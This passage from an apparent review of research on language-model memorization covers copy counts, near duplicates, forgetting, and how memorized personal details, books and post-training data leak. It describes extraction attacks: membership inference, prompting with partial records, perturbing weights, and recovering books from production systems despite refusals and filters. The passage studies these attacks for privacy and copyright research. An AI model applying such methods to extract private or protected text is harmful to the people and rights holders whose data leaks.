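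Deduplication also misses some heavily repeated text. Carlini and colleagues prompted the same models with passages from the original C4. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies, removing repeated substrings cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. Above about 100 copies, deduplication made no difference. Carlini and colleagues suggest that no definition of a duplicate covers every case, so some versions of the most widely copied passages remain in the data.

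### Assigning copy counts at random

All of these results come from text that was already repeated on the web, and such text is unusual. Licences and menus, for example, are formulaic and therefore easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196. The less repeated group consisted mainly of blank space. Comparing finished models cannot fully separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of the kind of text that people copy.

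In *Hubble* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Wei, Godbole and colleagues dealt with this problem by choosing at random how many copies of each text to include. Their main experiment uses four pairs of models, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and corpus size (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). Each pair has a standard model, trained on web text from the DCLM corpus, and a perturbed model, trained on almost the same text in the same order but with extra passages inserted.

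The inserted texts include passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, chat logs and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer of these counts for the smaller sets. Before inserting the texts, they searched the web corpus for matching documents and removed 7,540 of them, since a text meant to appear once might otherwise have appeared dozens of times. They placed each copy whole between two ordinary documents.

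The insertions came to 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. With so small a share of inserted text, the perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones on ordinary benchmarks. To check whether the different kinds of insertion interfered with one another, Wei and colleagues also trained three smaller models with only one category each. Their results matched those of the combined model, so the categories do not seem to have interfered.

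Because passages are randomly assigned a number of copies, those with 256 copies should on average be as famous and as predictable as those with none. If a model predicts the copied passages better, the copies are the cause. The standard models provide a check. They trained on none of the inserted texts, so they should predict every group equally well.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 already trained models recalled scholarly references. In 16 of these models, from four families, model size and the amount of training text on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall. This fits the idea that repetition helps models remember, but the study was observational, and topics with more text may also differ in other ways that make their references easier to recall. The study also tested recall of facts, which a model can learn without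 memorizing any passage word for word.

Random assignment still requires texts that don't overlap. In one set of test questions, many items began with the same sentence, and Wei and colleagues had put some of these in the zero-copy group and others in the groups with many copies. The perturbed models did well even on the zero-copy items, so they concluded that they could not use this set to study the effect of copies.

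### Larger models need fewer copies

Wei and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the smaller one at the same copy count, and that its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. The table gives their membership inference results for passages from little-known books. Each figure is the probability that a model predicts an inserted passage better than a passage from the zero-copy group. All three models trained on 500 billion tokens.

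| Copies | Standard 8B (no insertions) | Perturbed 1B | Perturbed 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard model's figures should all be 0.50, so differences of up to about 0.05 are probably noise. One copy has no clear effect in either perturbed model. The larger model reaches 0.73 at 16 copies and the smaller one at 64. The invented biographies show a similar gap. In this experiment, a model about seven times larger needed roughly a quarter as many copies, but two sizes are too few to establish a general rule.

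These figures measure whether a passage has affected a model. It takes more copies for the model to recite the passage. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, Wei and colleagues detected an effect on the loss for Wikipedia passages at 4 copies, but word-for-word recitation began to appear only at 16.

Xu and colleagues measured recitation over much longer stretches. They trained models on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of them from old books. For each of several copy counts, they included a random group of 500 excerpts, each repeated that many times. They then prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The table gives the longest continuation each model reproduced without error, with the number of excerpts that reached this length in brackets.

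| Copies | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With fewer than 8 copies, none of the models reproduced even 50 tokens. With 128 copies, the largest model recited 8,000 tokens of almost half the excerpts, while the 3-billion-parameter model did so for only three excerpts.

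A model can learn a good deal about a text before it recites any of it, and the change to reciting can be abrupt. In the largest model, going from 1 copy to 8 lowered perplexity on the excerpts from 16.1 to 3.4, a large improvement in prediction. But at 8 copies, the model's continuations overlapped with the originals hardly more than unrelated passages overlap with each other. At 64 copies, the overlap score was 0.89 out of 1.

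Larger models seem to memorize faster at least partly because they have more capacity. They are also better at language, which might leave them less to learn about each passage. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) rules out this advantage by using sequences with no statistical structure. Larger models still memorized these faster, and the total amount they could store grew in proportion to their number of parameters.

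### The same copies have less effect in a larger corpus

The two Hubble corpora contain the same inserted texts, repeated the same number of times, but the larger corpus has five times as much other text. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus needed more copies to reach the same level of memorization as the one trained on the smaller corpus. Wei and colleagues call this dilution.

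This is probably because the model partly forgets a passage between one copy and the next. The shorter run had about 48,000 weight updates, so a passage with 256 copies came up about once every 190 updates, compared with about once every 930 in the longer run.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, had found the same effect with benchmark questions. They measured corpus size against the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when the corpus was twice the Chinchilla size. They detected no effect when it was 15 times the Chinchilla size.

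Both results suggest that a passage's share of the training data matters as well as its copy count. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a rough figure for this share. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, 94% of the memorized sequences the paper examined had occurred at least once per 5 million training examples.

Wei and colleagues recommend larger corpora to reduce memorization, but in their experiment they kept the number of copies fixed as the corpus grew. When a developer adds more of the web, popular text usually gains copies too. A larger corpus should therefore help most with text that appears in only a few places, such as a password leaked on one site, and much less with a bestseller that people widely quote and repost. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code* despite training on about 15 trillion tokens.

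### Late copies have more effect than early ones

To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens apiece. They inserted all the copies in one half or one quarter of the training run. The finished model showed no memorization on the researchers' tests when the copies came only in the first quarter, but putting them only in the last quarter caused more memorization than spreading the same copies throughout training.

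Putting all the copies in one quarter of the run also places them closer together, which could itself increase memorization. But the spacing was the same in the first-quarter and last-quarter models, so the difference between those two must come from timing. In versions of the models saved during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were appearing, peaked when they stopped, and then declined.

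Bordt and colleagues saw the same decline. They inserted questions up to 144 times early in the training of a small model, and the model's advantage on those questions had disappeared after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of text. The new text seems to matter, because some of the advantage remained when they instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Weight decay, a standard step that slightly shrinks every weight at each update, sped up the forgetting, though forgetting happened without it too.

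The two studies are harder to reconcile on the timing of copies. Bordt and colleagues found that the model retained questions best when their copies were spread evenly through training, and less well when the copies tended to come late. However, they scattered all the copies at random, so even the "late" questions usually had some early copies. Wei and colleagues tested late exposure more strongly by putting every copy in the last quarter of training.

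Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text early in training. Developers can do this only if they know which text is sensitive, and then removing it is usually safer. Early placement makes more sense for text that a model should learn from but not recite, such as licensed books. The results also suggest that repetition in midtraining is riskier than repetition early in pretraining, because little new text follows it.

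### How far these models are from the frontier

Training the largest Hubble model took about 2.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 1,500 times as many. The timing results come from even smaller runs than those in the main Hubble experiment.

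The number of copies a frontier model needs to recite a text is therefore uncertain, because a larger model needs fewer copies but a larger corpus weakens the effect of each one. When Bordt and colleagues increased model and corpus size in the Chinchilla ratio, the effect of a given number of copies followed no consistent trend. Developers now often train on many more tokens per parameter than that ratio, which should weaken the effect of each copy.

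The one test with a much larger model does not settle the question. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters whose developers inserted book passages into the training data at set frequencies. Neither model recited the passages at any frequency. However, the developers had trained them with Goldfish loss, which prevents recitation by leaving some tokens out of the loss. The result is evidence that this method works, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained without it might behave very differently.

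## Why copy counts do not explain all memorization

Researchers usually count copies by searching for exact matches. By that count, some passages that models reproduce appeared only once or a few times in the training data. Many of these had near duplicates that an exact search misses, and others are so predictable that a model can produce them without having stored them. For the remaining cases, researchers disagree about whether a model can memorize a long passage from a single exposure and whether it ever really forgets one.

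### Near duplicates add up

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether a model memorizes a passage better when it also sees slightly different versions of it. They generated 100-token passages, placed ten versions of each in a public-domain book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then scored how well membership inference could tell these passages from similar ones the model had never seen, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect. Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90, and a single copy gave 0.59. One original and nine versions with four tokens replaced in each gave 0.87. Replacing 32 tokens in each version lowered the score to 0.68, still above the score for a single copy.

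The score does not rise evenly with the number of copies, so it can't show how much effect each altered copy has. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), the same researchers also trained models on one, two and more exact copies, then found how many exact copies gave the same score as a set of altered ones. Dividing that number by the number of altered copies gives the share of an exact copy's effect that each altered copy keeps.

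| Change to a 100-token passage | Share of an exact copy's effect |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered across the training data | 0.48 |
| Pieces shuffled so that 10% of token pairs swap order | 0.53 |
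| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The ranges in the first two rows cover four small models (GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B). The other rows are for GPT-Neo alone.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, "as much as 0.8", and Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) gives 60% to 80% for a passage with a tenth of its text changed. Replacing a tenth of the tokens had a smaller effect. The upper end of that range seems to come from insertions, which leave long stretches of the passage intact.

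Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. When Shilov and colleagues replaced ten tokens with plausible alternatives, an altered copy kept 0.65 of the effect, compared with 0.54 when they used random tokens. Among the paraphrases, the effect rose with the number of four-token sequences left unchanged, which averaged 29 for GPT-4o and 8 for Llama. Semantic duplicates therefore seem to contribute little to recitation. This may not hold for much larger models, given Kazdan and colleagues' results with translations. Shilov and colleagues also caution that they further trained existing small models rather than training large ones from scratch.

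Near duplicates are common even in cleaned data. SlimPajama is a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies in it. They searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions and extrapolated to the rest, estimating that each passage had an average of about 4,000 more versions within 14 token edits of the original. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ mainly in the name and a few facts. They measured that a copy this close has at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy on memorization. If that holds at such high counts, the 4,000 versions have the effect of at least 2,400 exact copies, so a passage with 1,000 exact copies behaves as if it had at least 3,400. Deleting repeated 50-token substrings would still leave about 2,500 versions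 within 20 edits. These passages were unusually repetitive, and most text will have far fewer near duplicates.

This complicates earlier studies of copy counts. In the Pile, which Carlini and colleagues used, almost 30% of the repeated sequences had a near duplicate with at most four tokens changed, and 10% had as many near duplicates as exact ones. Some of the memorization that Carlini and colleagues attributed to exact copies must therefore come from near duplicates. The problem is smaller for Wei and colleagues, who removed matching documents first. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a 2025 conference talk, raises a related objection to using string matching to decide whether a text was in the training data.

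### Text that a model can produce without storing it

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that the Pythia models can reproduce. These models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters and trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. A passage counted as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The researchers divided such passages into three groups:

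- Recited text has at least six duplicates in the Pile. Most of the prose in this group is web boilerplate, scripture, software licences and other legal text.
- Reconstructed text follows a pattern with one logical continuation, either a repeated phrase or a sequence of rising numbers such as a chapter index. A model can complete it without ever having seen it.
- Recollected text is everything else, meaning passages with few copies and no such pattern.

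They chose six duplicates because perplexity best separates memorized from unmemorized passages at about that number. It hardly separates them in heavily repeated text.

Recited text made up most of the memorized text in every model. The recollected share grew fastest with model size, from 4.5% in the smallest model to 11.3% in the largest. Reconstruction barely increased; even a very small model can continue a list of numbers.

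The growth in recollection does not necessarily mean that larger models memorize more from rare exposures. Recollection includes everything that fits neither of the other two groups, and the rules for those groups are narrow. Prashanth and colleagues note that most of the recollected code follows templates outside their two patterns. The recollected prose is often legal or religious, and they suspect that it exists in many versions with small differences in translation or numbering. Those would be near duplicates of the kind that Shilov and colleagues studied. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) compares the models' attention weights (which control how much each token draws on earlier ones) across the three groups. It concludes that recollection is not a distinct form of memorization and that its examples belong in the other two groups.

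Predictability also affects memorization in text with no obvious template. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when a text is repetitive or regular and high when it is hard to guess. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Memorization Law*, reported a linear relation between the entropy of training text and how well the open OLMo models had memorized it. Lower-entropy text is easier to memorize, as the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains. The published version of the study, *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (2026), states the relation for sets of texts because measures computed on single texts had not given reliable results. The relation therefore can't show whether a model has memorized a particular letter or article. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a reason for the relation. If the training data continues an opening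 in many different ways, the model spreads its probability among them and is less likely to reproduce any one.

Experiments with random strings seem to contradict this. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained repeatedly on strings of random letters guessed low-entropy strings better at first, but then memorized them more slowly than high-entropy ones. The two results are compatible if "easier to memorize" means that the model starts closer to reciting the text. Suppose a model already ranks the correct token first at 45 of the 50 positions in a licence. To pass the usual test, it has to learn only the other five, but it has to learn nearly all 50 for a random string. It can therefore pass sooner on the licence even if it learns less from each copy. So a high extraction rate on low-entropy text partly measures how well the model could predict the text before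 seeing it.

### Can a model memorize text it has seen once?

The strongest case against single-exposure memorization comes from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, by Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts of Stanford. They began with passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had apparently memorized despite their being very rare in the training data. They read these by hand and found four explanations:

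| Type | Share | Why the passage looks memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The text is a standard form, and the prompt usually supplies the details that vary |
| Variation | 21% | Other copies differ in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a pattern, such as a number sequence |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common patterns by a rule visible in the prompt |

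In each case, either the string search had undercounted the copies or the model could already produce the passage before it appeared in training.

Memorized one-off passages might be hard to find this way, so the Stanford researchers also ran an experiment. They took a saved checkpoint (a copy of the model from partway through training) and continued training it on the original data, inserting a new passage once in the first batch. Each passage came from a web page published after the Pile was collected. They tested the model every 10 steps for 200 steps, using many prompts taken from the passage, and recorded the longest stretch it could reproduce.

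The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 12 tokens on average at its peak, 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. When the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens, the model reproduced about five tokens. These figures are for batches of 128 examples. Larger batches weakened the effect, presumably because each passage then contributes less to the update. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The researchers conclude that a model of this size or smaller is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure in ordinary pretraining.

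This is good evidence about paragraphs but weaker evidence about short secrets, since 12 tokens could hold a name and a town. A password is more like the shuffled text, though, and the model memorized very little of that. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about models a hundred times larger. In the same study, the larger model memorized more than the smaller one from half as many exposures, and later checkpoints memorized more than earlier ones, so the 12-token limit probably rises as models improve.

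The long-tail argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* appears to point the other way. Its author, Vitaly Feldman, is writing about classification, where a learner has to give each example the right label, such as "bird" for a photograph. He uses the counterfactual definition of memorization, applied to labels:

mem(i) = P(correct label for example i, trained with i) − P(correct label for example i, trained without i)

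If the learner labels a photograph correctly only when that photograph was in its training data, the score is close to 1.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many mostly rare subtypes, such as a certain species seen from a certain angle. A dataset of n examples will contain some subtypes exactly once. If such a subtype makes up about 1/n of all cases, the learner will probably meet it again, and remembering its label will help. If the subtype is far rarer, remembering its label will barely help. The learner can't tell from one example how rare the subtype is, so the best policy is to remember the label either way.

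Failing to fit examples that appear only once can raise a model's error substantially. Feldman considers a dataset of n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subtypes, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. Each example that a learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%. This increase nearly disappears without a long tail that includes enough subtypes with frequencies around 1/n.

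Feldman's claim and the Stanford result can both be true, because the first is about labels and the best possible learner, while the second is about long strings of text and particular language models. A model could learn from one document which treaty ended a minor war, and be less accurate if it didn't, without being able to recite a sentence of that document. The Stanford researchers note that the texts language models recite are neither rare nor noisy, which makes them a poor match for Feldman's examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far this kind of theory applies to typical datasets.

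*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical check of Feldman's theory on language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of their features. The most useful comparison is in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), which trained models on artificial languages with known rules. At the point where a model had learned a high-entropy language best, a counterfactual measure like Feldman's showed that it had memorized nearly all its training strings, but a test of whether it could reproduce those strings, with a fixed threshold, showed no memorization. Much of the dispute over single exposures therefore depends on how memorization is measured. For leakage, the relevant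 measure is whether the model outputs the text, and the Stanford experiment is more informative about that than Feldman's theorem.

### When memorization happens during training

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined when Pythia models memorize and why some passages need more copies than others. They split the change in a model's loss on a passage x into contributions from each training example z:

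change in loss on x due to z = −(sensitivity of x) × (size of the update from z) × cos θ

Sensitivity is how much the loss on x changes when the weights change. θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the loss on x. A positive cosine means training on z helps the model predict x, and a negative one means it undoes some of what the model had learned about x.

One study compared recited and recollected passages, as categorized by Prashanth and colleagues, with unmemorized passages that had similar copy counts. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited passages diverged from that of the comparison group after 256 steps, and the loss on recollected passages after about 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorized passages, almost double the figure for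 the comparison groups. The model's score on a basic grammar test levelled off at about the same time, so it was memorizing text while still learning basic grammar.

Training on a memorized passage also helped the model predict that passage more than usual. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, around 0.25 for recollected text and 0.18 for the comparison groups. For the other training data, the cosine was negative from step 256 onwards with recited passages and stayed near zero with recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that ordinary training has little effect on recollected text but constantly overwrites recited text, which then needs further copies to restore it.

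The overwriting of recited text would explain why memorization faded in Hubble's timing runs once the copies stopped, and why *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* found a strong recency bias in OLMo 2 13B. Early memorization is compatible with late vulnerability because copies of a heavily repeated passage normally keep appearing until the end of training.

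The claim about recollected text is less secure. Eichin and colleagues selected passages that the finished model could recite, which excluded any rare passage that training had overwritten, so the selected passages were bound to look durable. If the Stanford researchers are right, many of these passages also have near duplicates elsewhere in the data that keep refreshing the model's memory of them. The study by Eichin and colleagues is small, with 32 passages in each of its four groups, and it estimates the training updates by simulating them at saved checkpoints because the original updates are not available.

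### Whether a model has forgotten a passage

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed passages that appeared only once, early in the training of two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They kept only passages that a compression program could not shrink by more than a fifth, which excludes simple repetition. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 32 tokens from a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the 64 tokens that actually followed.

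The number of edits went up and down over time with no trend, whereas it would have risen if the models had been steadily forgetting. Some passages needed more than 50 edits at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 at a checkpoint within the next 10,000 steps, although the model had not trained on them again.

Duan and colleagues suspected that the text was still in the weights and that further training was acting on it like random noise. To test this, they took the model from step 10,000, added a small random number to every weight, and checked its output. They did this 200 times for each passage and kept the best result. This recovered the passages that would later reappear, often nearly complete. It did not recover passages that the model never recited or passages it had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness failed to recover the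 hidden passages. However, these passages had a clearly lower loss than the others, so a developer could detect them without altering the weights.

These results show that a model can hold most of a passage it fails to recite, but not that it learned the passage from one exposure. Both examples that Duan and colleagues print look like stock text: an automated reply from an Ubuntu help channel, and a blog disclaimer telling readers to verify product claims with the manufacturer. They repeated the analysis without passages that shared 30 consecutive tokens with other training text, but a copy with a change every 20 tokens would pass that filter and, by Shilov and colleagues' measurements, still have most of the effect of an exact copy. The comparison passages don't establish learning from one exposure either, because the researchers chose the hidden passages, but not the comparison passages,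 for being recited later.

A model's failure to recite a passage when prompted is weak evidence that it has forgotten the passage. The results of exact-match tests can even depend on the computer that runs them. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorized by the same models, which they attributed to small numerical differences in hardware and software. Loss is a better test. If a model predicts a passage no better than comparable text it has never seen, there is much less reason to think it still remembers the passage. The Hubble and contamination studies made such comparisons, so their findings of forgetting are more convincing than a failure to recite would be.

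A developer who tests a checkpoint and then trains it further should also test the final model, because the extra training may bring a passage back. Unlearning can likewise stop a model from reciting a text without removing it from the weights. The effect on leakage depends on access, since anyone who downloads an open model can add noise to its weights, while a chatbot user can't.

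## How memorized text leaks

A memorized passage leaks when a model outputs it to someone who wasn't meant to have it. That person needs a prompt that makes the passage likely, enough attempts for it to appear, and a way past any filter on the output. They also have to recognize the passage as genuine, because a model can generate a fake phone number that looks real. All of this is easier with an open model, since anyone who downloads it can calculate the probability of any text and sample as often as they like. It is also easier for someone who already has part of the text.

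### Personal details

Wei and colleagues inserted biographies of invented people, among other texts, into the Hubble training data and randomly assigned the number of copies of each. Each biography follows a template with nine details, such as nationality, university, date of birth and a long random identifier. The researchers then simulated an attacker who wants one detail, such as the university, and varied what the attacker already knew. In the easiest case, the attacker has the whole biography except the university. In harder cases, the attacker has only the sentences before it, or only the name and nationality. In the hardest, the attacker has only the name. The model answered either by assigning the highest probability to one of a list of candidates or by writing the answer itself.

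When the attacker already had most of the facts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus was close to 100% accurate on biographies with just 16 copies. It was much less accurate when the attacker had only a name. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which contain details about real people. Someone with a partly redacted copy of a record is therefore better placed to extract the missing details than someone who has only a name.

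Sixteen copies in a corpus of 100 billion tokens is the same share of the text as 2,400 copies in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. A smaller share would be enough for a larger model, but these experiments can't show how much smaller.

Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on reworded versions of the biographies instead of identical copies. At high copy counts, the name-only attack extracted more from this model than from the one trained on identical copies. A likely reason is that identical copies teach the model to continue a fixed sequence of sentences, and a prompt that jumps from the name straight to the university breaks that sequence. Rewordings present the facts in different contexts, so the model learns to connect each fact with the name.

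Leakage also differed between occupations, email addresses and identifiers, so a model can reveal one fact from a document but not another. Indirect leaks were harder to produce. The researchers inserted chat logs, each written to fit a described personality, under random usernames. When the models had to match a username to one of ten personality descriptions, they did little better than guessing. When they had to match a description to one of ten usernames, their best accuracy was 34%, on chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing.

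Sometimes an attacker only wants to know whether a record was in the training data, which can be revealing if the data came from, say, a clinic. Wei and colleagues tried four methods of this attack, called membership inference, on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the best score of the four, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Copies | Biographies | Little-known books | Test questions |
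|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A record is almost safe from these methods if it has one copy, but not safe at all if it has 64. The best score for all the inserted biographies pooled together is 0.71, which doesn't describe either case well.

### Books

Averages are even more misleading for books. Developers usually report what share of randomly chosen training passages a model reproduces, which is small, but copyright claims are about particular works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorization one book at a time. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training.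 They picked half of the 200 at random and the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

For each book, a program gives the model the first half of a 100-token passage and computes the probability that it reproduces the second half exactly. The program then moves ten characters forward and repeats the test, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one second half whose probability is above a chosen threshold. The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors in the Meta case.

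| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

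Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorized practically all of Orwell's *1984*. An average this low can include a fully memorized book, since a model that memorized one book in 200 completely and the others not at all would average 0.5%. For most of the 200 books in the study, the model could reproduce less than 2% of the text, even when the study counted passages with only a 0.1% probability of being reproduced, its lowest threshold.

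Similar models can also differ widely on the same book. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Longer prompts sometimes reveal much more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in the Llama model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low score on the standard test therefore doesn't show that someone who owns a copy of the book couldn't extract much more of it by pasting in several pages.

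These differences probably arise because the training data contains more copies of popular books, including quotations, excerpts and other editions. Cooper and colleagues did not count copies, but they found some supporting evidence. The seven largest models all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain famous passages that many websites quote. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates where he quotes the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

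In Hubble, Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and little-known old books into the training data the same number of times. The smaller model memorized both equally well, and the larger one memorized the popular books only slightly better. A book's fame therefore seems to matter little when the number of copies is equal, at least in models of this size.

Exact matching also misses text copied almost word for word. In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby* and accepted outputs within five token edits of the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this added 1,606 passages that had not passed the 0.1% threshold for an exact match, compared with only 76 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

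For 1,289 of the 1,606 passages, the chance of getting the exact text was zero, because the researchers let the model choose only among its 40 most likely tokens at each step and the original token was not always among them. Yet the 1,606 passages had an average 8.6% chance of coming out nearly word for word, and one had an 86% chance. Typical differences were as small as a space beside a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel, which would be near duplicates of one another.

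A model can also memorize a passage that can't be recovered in practice, as with much of *The Da Vinci Code*. For the books they tested on Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold for memorization at probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, based on similar text from outside the training data. Text at the top of that range would take about a billion trillion attempts to appear once. They therefore propose calling text extractable only if the model has memorized it and is almost certain to output it within a realistic number of attempts.

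A few books meet even a strict version of that standard. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to regenerate almost all of the 304-page *Harry Potter* novel from a few words of its opening line. Commercial systems add refusals and output filters, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues still recovered between 4% and 96% of the same novel from four such models in 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

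Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe two opposite rulings from November 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its answers, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. American courts had not yet addressed the question. Lemley and Cooper think that under current law they will most likely take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*, and text that a model generates with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would not count, however clear the evidence of memorization. Lemley and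 Cooper find this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he previously represented defendants in several of the AI cases they discuss.

### Post-training data

Developers often keep their post-training data secret because it contributes a lot to a model's quality. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that users can extract much of this data from an open model. Post-training wraps conversations in formatting markers that pretraining text normally lacks. A user can make the model generate new text in the style of its post-training data by using these markers. To check their results, Barbero and colleagues used models with published post-training data. They generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and searched 939,000 training examples for the closest match to each sample.

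Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the data that can be extracted. Comparing characters suggested that the model had memorized almost nothing, even though it had reproduced one multiple-choice arithmetic question with the right answer, almost the same worked solution and four different wrong options. The two texts had a character-based similarity score of 0.70, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9, but an embedding model rated them 0.99 similar.

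This estimate depends on what counts as memorized. Textbook exercises resemble one another, so a model could write a new one that closely matches a training example by chance. A comparison with similar exercises from outside the training data, of the kind Cooper and colleagues recommend, would show how often this happens.

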